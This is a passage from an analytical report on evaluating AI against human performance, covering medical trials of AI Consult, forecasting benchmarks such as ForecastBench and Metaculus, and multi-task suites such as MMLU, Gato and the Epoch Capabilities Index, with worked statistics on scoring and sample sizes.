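The Nairobi study contains an even closer comparison, because the underlying model was GPT-4o throughout. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the group with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster and coached its clinicians to act on the alerts. Over the next seven weeks, the reduction was 13%. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, so the improvement is uncertain, but the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40%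 to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

The best objection to this evidence is that the models were old. The table shows the time between each model's public release and the study's publication.

| Study | Model | Age at publication | Result for its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 19 months | No significant gain in diagnosis |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14 months | Fewer errors, no significant change in how patients felt |
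| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | 21 to 22 months | No better than other sources |

Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, which would address the problems that Bean and colleagues found. The negative results may therefore no longer hold, but this is no reason to rely on exam scores instead. GPT-4o already scored near the top of the exams, so later models had little room to improve, and any progress they have made with real patients would hardly show in their scores.

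Much of this ageing was avoidable. Goh and colleagues collected all their data in one month at the end of 2023 but published ten months later. Korom and colleagues, by contrast, published about three months after their last patient visit.

Nobody has yet measured how well exam scores predict clinical results across models, because that would take a trial for each of many models. The three studies in the table cover only four models, and all three tested people who had help from a model. To match doctors, a candidate would have to see patients by itself, and success as an assistant does not establish that it could.

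Records from one trial can speed up the testing of the next model. In Penda's comparison group, AI Consult ran in the background without showing its alerts, so Korom and colleagues could see what it would have flagged. They also compared its final alerts with the doctors' ratings across the study. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended on a red light for treatment and in 34% of those that ended on green. A tester could run a new model on the same saved notes within days and check whether it separates good visits from bad ones better than AI Consult did. The tester would still need new visits to learn whether clinicians would heed the model's alerts and whether their patients would recover.

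## Forecasting: predictions that can be scored only after the event

Nearly all of the time a forecasting test takes is spent waiting for outcomes. A candidate can write down a thousand predictions in a day, and a program can score them as soon as the outcomes are public.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster states the probability that an event will happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, define it as

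Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores

- (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on every question. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, and an exaggerated 90% scores a worse 0.25. Counting right and wrong answers doesn't encourage the same honesty, because a forecast of 51% then counts the same as one of 99%.

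Another common measure is *calibration*, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows its weakness with the election of a pope from 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing about who will win. One who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others has worse calibration but is more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, but the gap is tiny (0.0085 against 0.0099).

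Rare events generally have little influence on an average Brier score, where lower is better. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have an even chance of happening and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the rest averages 0.125. One who has no insight into rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others ranks higher, with an average of about 0.10. Yet a warning of a rare disaster might be worth far more than that improvement.

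### Why an honest test has to wait

A correct forecast is weak evidence of forecasting ability if the answer was already public, because the model may have read it in training or found it by searching. The dependable method is to collect forecasts while the questions are open and score them after the questions *resolve*, meaning the outcome is known.

The length of the wait depends on the question. Karger and colleagues' benchmark, ForecastBench, collects some forecasts at eight time horizons, from seven days to ten years. A ten-year forecast made in 2024 will resolve in 2034. According to the project's slides, *ForecastBench* (2025), maintenance will continue until at least mid-2027, so scoring that forecast will require more funding.

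Long-range forecasts by people show how slowly results arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, the researchers could score 38 near-term questions.

Short-range accuracy is an uncertain guide to long-range accuracy. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study of *superforecasters*, people with consistently excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The value of a forecast therefore depends heavily on its range, and AI forecasters have not existed long enough to measure how fast their accuracy declines over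 several years.

### How many questions separate two forecasters

If two forecasters answer the same questions, testers can subtract one Brier score from the other on each question and average the differences. This removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. The number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level is

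*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With a true difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15, *n* is 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.0004 = 441, or about 440 questions. Halving the true difference to 0.01 raises the number to about 1,760.

The required number of questions also rises when the questions are related. Many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election, so a forecaster who guessed the winner correctly gained on all of them. If questions come in groups of *m* and the differences within a group correlate at *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which raises the requirement from 440 questions to about 1,230.

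When every question depends on the same event, adding questions cannot remove luck from the scores. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether a long series of later tosses will favour heads or tails by two to one. An honest forecaster, who can't see the hidden toss, gives heads a 50% chance each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler who always gives heads a two-thirds chance scores 0.22 if the hidden toss favoured heads and 0.33 if it favoured tails. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a contest includes gamblers who favour heads and others who favour tails, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

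Repeating the test in separate periods, with questions that depend on different events, shows which forecasters scored well by gambling. But each new period makes a live test take longer.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Every two weeks, ForecastBench releases 1,000 questions from a bank that a program updates each night. "Dataset" questions come from templates applied to public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Half of the 1,000 questions combine two others, and forecasters estimate the probability of each combination of outcomes. Developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts, which makes answering by hand impractical.

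Karger and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters. In 2024, the superforecasters were more accurate than the best language model (*p* < 0.001), and the leading models did about as well as the public.

The gap has since closed or nearly closed. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* uses the Brier Index, a rescaled score on which always guessing 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. When the index was introduced in March 2026, superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi's ranked above them on market questions. This was somewhat earlier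 than expected, since Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* had mentioned in February that the institute's work suggested AI would overtake people in late 2026.

The statistically indistinguishable results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead that the test was too imprecise to detect. The *p*-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. If Cassi were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least the observed margin in about 41% of such tests. For the other systems, the figure is about 15%.

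The human side of the comparison is also old. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the systems of 2026 answered different questions. The institute therefore can't compare scores question by question, which would be more precise, and relies on a statistical extrapolation instead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. The institute could have updated the baseline sooner, but human forecasts are expensive. According to Hindustan Times, a single forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

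ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for market questions, so a system can also do well by repeating the price, without any judgement of its own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 with that price and found that 442 had done worse. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain across so many tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Cassi's higher rank on market questions is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. Copying cannot explain the results on dataset questions, which have no market price. On those questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July.

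A new system appears on that leaderboard after about ten days, once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, and on the main one after 50 days. These early results mostly cover short-range forecasts. Good Judgment points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that most of those were short-range.

### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus, which has its own definition of AGI for a question about when it will arrive, runs tournaments for *bots*. These are automated forecasters that developers usually build from one or more language models plus software for research. From January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, which prevented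 copying.

Metaculus picked its bot team by performance on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky guesses on the 99 questions both groups answered. It then combined the forecasts within each team and compared the two combined forecasts. On its scale, zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

| Tournament | Shared questions | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
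|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots' improvement is too large to dismiss as chance, but the spring result doesn't show which team is better. Given the width of the interval, detecting a true gap of 1.25 would take about 1,650 questions. With three tournaments a year and 99 shared questions in each, that would take five and a half years, or less than two if the Pros answered all 297 questions each time.

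Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot, a better showing than the team result suggests. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so some of the bots' strength came from combining them. In February 2026, before the spring results, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete together. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. In the spring Cup, a bot from the forecasting company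 Preseen had come third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

A Cup is a weak test of who forecasts best, because the winner among hundreds of entrants was probably lucky as well as skilled. Three AIs in the top five are harder to explain by luck than one, but bots built on the same few language models may make the same lucky forecasts. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

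Rankings also depend on who enters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simple bot that Metaculus entered in the spring Cup. It came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

Success in these contests may not extend to other kinds of forecast. A *conditional* forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions. Experts at the institute think AI still trails superforecasters on these questions, but a benchmark that could confirm this is not finished.

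### Testing on past events

To avoid the wait, testers can ask about events that have already happened and restrict the model to information from before them. This *backtest* gives a result within hours, and developers can repeat it as often as they like to compare versions of a system. Human forecasters who remember the answers can't be retested this way.

Paleka and colleagues found that answers leak into these tests in several ways, including through the choice of questions, which can give the answers away. For example, one question from 2021 was whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a tester in 2025 already had the answer, it had to be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction.

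Web searches limited to a past period can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January–September 2024, it returned a page, dated January, about the winner of that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

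The model's own training data may extend past the cutoff its developer states. OpenAI gives GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff as October 2023. But when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place of a meeting that month between the US and Chinese presidents. They caution that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a visit.

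Questions written from old news articles have a different fault. The news mostly reports things that happened, so "yes" becomes the better guess even for very unlikely events. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. It could not have known about the events, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

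Testers can repair some of these faults. They can keep only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now, and limit searches to a fixed archive of reliably dated articles. The safest cutoff for a model's knowledge is its release date, but if the model was released today, testers who use that cutoff must again wait for events to happen. Paleka and colleagues show that a high backtest score could come from leaks, but they do not show that leaks raised the published scores of AI forecasters. The possibility is enough to make a high backtest score poor evidence for a claim of human-level forecasting.

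*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) instead tests forecasts about a simulated world, so scoring does not depend on real events. Testers would still need forecasts of real events to learn whether skill in the simulation carries over.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Some forecasts can be shown to be wrong before the event because they contradict each other. If a system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one of the numbers is too high. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten rules of probability into tests that need no outcomes. Under the *negation* rule, the chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%. Under the *conditional* rule, the chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second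 if the first happens. A forecaster who puts those two chances at 50% and 40% must give a 20% chance to both events happening.

They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Then they compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives some of the correlations. A high positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

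| Measure | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rule for "either event happens" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined measure predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam did, so much of the link may arise because stronger models do better at everything. A second way of measuring violations gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional rule is the most promising because it did well on both sets of questions. It is also harder to satisfy without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation rule but fails the conditional one, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. The study covered only a few models from 2024, and picking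 the best of ten rules after seeing the results exaggerates how well that rule will work next time.

A forecaster can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules it had adjusted for, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. If developers trained a candidate to pass these checks, passing would therefore be weak evidence that it forecasts well, though failing would still show that some of its probabilities were wrong, since contradictory probabilities cannot all be right.

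Consistency checks would be most valuable for long-range questions, where the wait is longest. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 such checks, built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. A tester can run the checks on a new model today, but will have to wait until the questions resolve to learn whether the more consistent models were also more accurate on long-range questions.

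## Multi-task suites and what they leave out

Separate tests of images, driving, medicine and forecasting are scored in different units, such as crashes per million miles and Brier scores. A *multi-task suite* collects many kinds of task and usually combines the results into a single score. Researchers have built such suites for more than a decade, and language models have saturated most of the older ones.

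### From Atari games to exam questions

An early suite, the Arcade Learning Environment, lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. As Lanctot, Larson and colleagues explain in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), its purpose was to measure performance across more than fifty games instead of one. The usual score puts every game on a common scale:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

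A score of 0 means the system did no better than pressing buttons at random, and 1 means it matched the human baseline, a professional games tester. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat that baseline on all 57 games in the common version of the Atari benchmark. However, its developers applied a general learning method afresh to each game, so no single trained system could play them all.

GLUE (2018) applied the same idea to English. The paper argues that people who know a language can use it for any task that involves it, so a program that understands English should manage many tasks too. Most of GLUE's tasks involve one or two sentences, for example deciding whether the second follows from the first. Programs passed its human baseline in about a year. SuperGLUE (2019) added harder formats, such as answering questions about a passage, but programs passed its human baseline in less than two years.

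MMLU (2020) replaced short language exercises with four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Its lead author was Dan Hendrycks, who later worked on the ten-ability AGI score. Crowd workers answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The expert baseline of 89.8% is an estimate based partly on the results of top candidates in real exams. Nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects, so a model that beats this figure has beaten the estimated score of a panel of specialists.

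For BIG-bench (2022), about 450 authors contributed tasks they expected to be difficult for language models. Researchers soon picked out 23 of these on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater. In the same study, they found that a model that wrote out its reasoning step by step beat the average rater on 17 of the 23.

Before Stanford researchers released HELM in 2022, developers had been choosing their own tests, and some prominent models had no test in common. The HELM team ran 30 models under the same conditions and measured properties such as fairness and efficiency as well as accuracy. Lanctot and colleagues note that a complete HELM evaluation can cost thousands of dollars.

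| Suite | Size | Human baseline | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | 57 games | One professional tester | Beaten on every game in 2020 |
| GLUE | 9 tasks | 87.1 | Passed in 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | 8 tasks | 89.8 | Passed in January 2021 |
| MMLU | 57 subjects, about 16,000 questions | 34.5% (crowd workers), 89.8% (expert estimate) | Leading models near the expert estimate by 2024 |
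| BIG-bench | 204 tasks | Average and best human raters | Reduced to 23 hard tasks, later saturated |
| HELM | 42 scenarios | None overall | Continued as several specialised leaderboards |

### One network, 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato (2022) is the clearest early example of one trained system doing many kinds of task. A single network with about 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It converted everything, including words, pixels and the positions of the robot's joints, into one stream of numbers and predicted what came next.

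DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks and compared it on each with the "expert" that had supplied the examples, usually another program trained only for that task. A score of 0% meant random behaviour and 100% meant matching the expert. Gato scored at least 50% on more than 450 tasks. This is a much lower standard than human level, because a score of 50% can mean poor play and many of the experts were programs.

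DeepMind also trained Gato on examples of the same tasks it used to score it, and Gato usually needed further training to do well on new ones. Its results on the 604 tasks therefore show how many tasks one network can learn, but give little evidence of how it would handle a new one. DeepMind later built RoboCat, a 2023 system for controlling robot arms, on Gato, and never turned the 604 tasks into a standard public test.

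### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an index to help users compare them. Version 5.0 has nine parts in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Category | Part | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for long office projects | 91 | 15% |
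| | AutomationBench-AA | Automates work in business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in real software projects | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks by typing commands | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows by typing commands | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
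| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions without guessing | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

A point on one part of a suite can mean something quite different from a point on another. FrontierCode scores a change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. AA-Omniscience gives two-thirds of its weight to accuracy and the rest to avoiding false answers. GDP.pdf counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion in its rubric.

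GDP.pdf counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion, which makes scores look low. It has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks. If each criterion were independent and Astra met 92% of them, it would pass about 0.92^13 ≈ 34% of tasks. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would mean Astra met fewer than 92% of the criteria, but a score of one third is still compatible with answers that are mostly right.

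The parts with the fewest tasks limit the precision of the whole index. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks but 15% of the weight, so each of its tasks counts about 43 times as much as an AA-Omniscience question. A model that passes half of these tasks has a margin of error of nearly 12 points on that part, or 1.8 points on the index. Artificial Analysis gives the model three attempts at each task, which reduces the margin somewhat. Differences between leading models can be smaller than 1.8 points. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55 on an earlier version of the index.

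The index has changed repeatedly in 2026:

- **Version 4.0 (January)** dropped three tests that leading models had mastered, including a harder edition of MMLU. Top models then scored 50 or below, VentureBeat reported.
- **Version 4.1.1 (August)** introduced new grading models and a new edition of a customer service test for banking. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores as a result, with Claude Opus 5 in first place at 63.
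- **Version 4.2 (September)** added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions.
- **Version 4.3 (September)** replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA and moved to a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, as Artificial Analysis announced.
- **Version 5.0 (autumn)** added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science and revised several other parts.

Only four of the nine parts that Artificial Analysis listed for version 4.1.1 of its index remain in version 5.0, all in revised editions. Scores of 60 in June and in November would therefore reflect different achievements. Artificial Analysis says it held back changes to keep the index stable while several major models came out, then decided that the pace of progress required an immediate update. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, with evaluations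 "outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

Some of the changes make cheating harder. Private tests made up 40% of the weight in version 4.2, twice their share in version 4.1. In version 5.0, the parts marked as private add up to 60%. Developers are less likely to have trained on private tasks, but outsiders can't check them for errors the way researchers checked ImageNet's labels.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links different tests

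Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model it compares. The research organisation Epoch AI instead uses existing results, although most models have been run on only some of the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the scores a complete table would contain.

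Their method assigns one number to each model's capability and another to each benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ( α_*b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

- *C_m* is the model's capability.
- *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals it scores 50%.
- α_*b* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
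- σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 100%.

The method can compare two models that took no test in common. In an invented example, all slopes are 1 and the difficulty of the medium test is set to 0.

| Model | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken |
| B | 73% | 12% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

1. σ(−1) is about 27%, so model A has a capability of −1.
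2. σ(1) is about 73%, so model B has a capability of 1.
3. B scored 12% on the hard test, and σ(−2) is about 12%. The hard test is therefore 2 units above B, at a difficulty of 3.
4. C scored 73% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit above the test, at 4.

So model C is 5 units more capable than model A. The method also predicts that A would score σ(−4), or about 2%, on the hard test. With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores.

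Such chains can carry errors from one model to another. If B's developers had trained it on questions from the hard test and raised its score there from 12% to 50%, the test would appear to have a difficulty of 1 instead of 3. C's estimated capability would drop from 4 to 2, although C had not changed. Real comparisons have many overlapping links, which dilutes the effect of any one score. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model. It acknowledges that developers can tune models to benchmarks and that a model's value may shift slightly when data on other models are added.

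The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and for 14 from developers' reports. This last group includes SuperGLUE, MMLU and the hard part of BIG-bench, which no longer distinguish the best models from one another but still help compare new models with older ones.

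Epoch adjusts the scores before using them. On a four-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75 = 60%. If a benchmark has faulty answers, Epoch raises the scores so that the best achievable result counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers had an error rate of 43%, so a score of 40% becomes 40 / 57, or about 70%. When a model has several results on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch uses the highest.

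The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *Methodology* explains that the uncertainty in every other model's score is relative to these two. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 is well inside that interval, so the index does not show whether it or Claude Fable 5 is more capable.

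Neither anchor is based on human performance. A rise from 130 to 150 shows progress, but no value on the scale represents human level, so the index cannot support a claim of AGI by itself. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

A single number summarizes results on the included benchmarks fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this second dimension "Claudiness" because Claude models score highest on it.

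### Lists of required feats

A system's average score can rise without the system meeting a definition of AGI. Some researchers have therefore listed feats that a system must perform to qualify. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews many such proposals and concludes that none is generally accepted.

Metaculus needed precise criteria so that it could score predictions about when AGI will arrive. Its question about the first general AI system requires a single system to do all of the following:

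- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person and can send it text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed model car, equivalent to a 1:8 scale Ferrari kit, from written instructions when it has suitable robot hardware
- score at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

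The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or report its progress while building the car. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has easier conditions, including a school mathematics exam and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

Metaculus requires all four feats, so a system that fails one can't make up for it with the others. Each feat is quick to test once a system is ready. Assembling the model car takes the most preparation because the system needs a working robot, but an attempt would take hours or days.

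Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew up ten tasks for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. The tasks, in shortened form, are:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and explain the characters' motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
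5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with equally little help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no help.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

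Marcus and Brundage count eight successes as strong evidence that a system is general. This threshold could shorten the test, because a system could reach eight without making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, which scientists may need decades to recognise. The books and screenplays are quick to produce, but judges may disagree about whether they succeed, and "Pulitzer-calibre" has no agreed margin of error, unlike a benchmark score.

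### Which of the four families appear

The table shows how each suite or list covers image recognition, driving, medicine and forecasting. "Activity" means the system does the task itself, and "questions" means it only answers questions about the task.

| Suite or list | Images | Driving | Medicine | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | Activity, on game screens | Simulation, in racing games | None | None |
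| GLUE and SuperGLUE | None | None | None | None |
| MMLU | None | None | Questions | None |
| BIG-bench | Pictures made of text characters | None | Questions | Questions |
| HELM, original version | None | None | Very few questions | None |
| Gato's tasks | Activity, such as captioning | Video games at most | None | None |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0 | Charts in documents | None | No dedicated part | None |
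| Epoch Capabilities Index | Activity, in a few benchmarks | None by name | Questions | None by name |
| Metaculus criteria | Activity, in conversation and assembly | None | Questions, through MMLU | None |
| Marcus and Brundage | Activity, watching a film | Video games at most | None | None |

None of these suites includes driving on a road, treating a patient or scoring predictions of future events. Image recognition is the only one of the four families that several suites test as an activity. It is also the only one in which a test set can contain everything the system needs to act. Medicine appears almost entirely as questions, and results on such questions did not predict whether GPT-4o would help its users.

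Suite builders test more than they include in their main scores. Artificial Analysis runs the medical test HealthBench and a test of college-level questions with images, but reports both separately from its index. HELM's developers have added separate editions for medicine and for images. These additions provide more graded questions and conversations, but they don't test models with real patients.

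Suites depend on rerunning the same tasks whenever a new model comes out. This explains the pattern better than cost alone, since forecasting is cheap to test. Epoch's index covers 264 models, and nobody could run a two-year screening trial for each of them. Forecasting questions also lose their value once the outcome is public, so every new model needs fresh ones.

Driving and medicine are also hard to add to Epoch's index because of how it links tests. Ho and colleagues can place two benchmarks on one scale only if enough models have taken both. Waymo's driving system, despite its long road record, has no MMLU score, and no general-purpose model has a road record. This is like the example above without model B. A driving benchmark added to the index would share no models with the rest, so its difficulty could take any value.

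Forecasting doesn't have this problem, so of the three missing activities, it is the one that suite builders could include now. ForecastBench already has results for many general-purpose models, and its 0-to-100 index could be rescaled, as Epoch rescales multiple-choice tests, so that always answering 50% counts as zero. Adding it would delay part of a new model's score by ten days to about seven weeks.

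### Whether a finite sample can stand for general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that adding more tasks would not solve the problem. Their title refers to a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to contain everything. The rooms are an odd assortment, with one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and her colleagues think benchmarks that claim to measure general ability resemble this museum, because any dataset is finite and reflects the choices of the people who made it.

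Their evidence comes from how builders chose the tasks. GLUE's tasks came from 30 proposals collected through an informal survey of colleagues, many of which were dropped for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward file formats. The final tasks did not systematically cover the skills that linguists consider necessary for understanding a language. ImageNet's coverage was also uneven. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images with a known location came from the United States and about 1% from China.

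Raji and colleagues also warn about how companies use the results. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, the company said this "marks an important milestone toward general AI". But DeBERTa's developers had trained it separately for the individual tasks, and it could not hold a conversation. Its performance on SuperGLUE's eight language tasks was poor evidence of what else it could do.

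Raji and colleagues examine claims of general ability within vision or language and set AGI aside. But if eight language tasks can't establish general understanding of language, they can hardly establish a broader intelligence. They still recommend benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, but suggest studying broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

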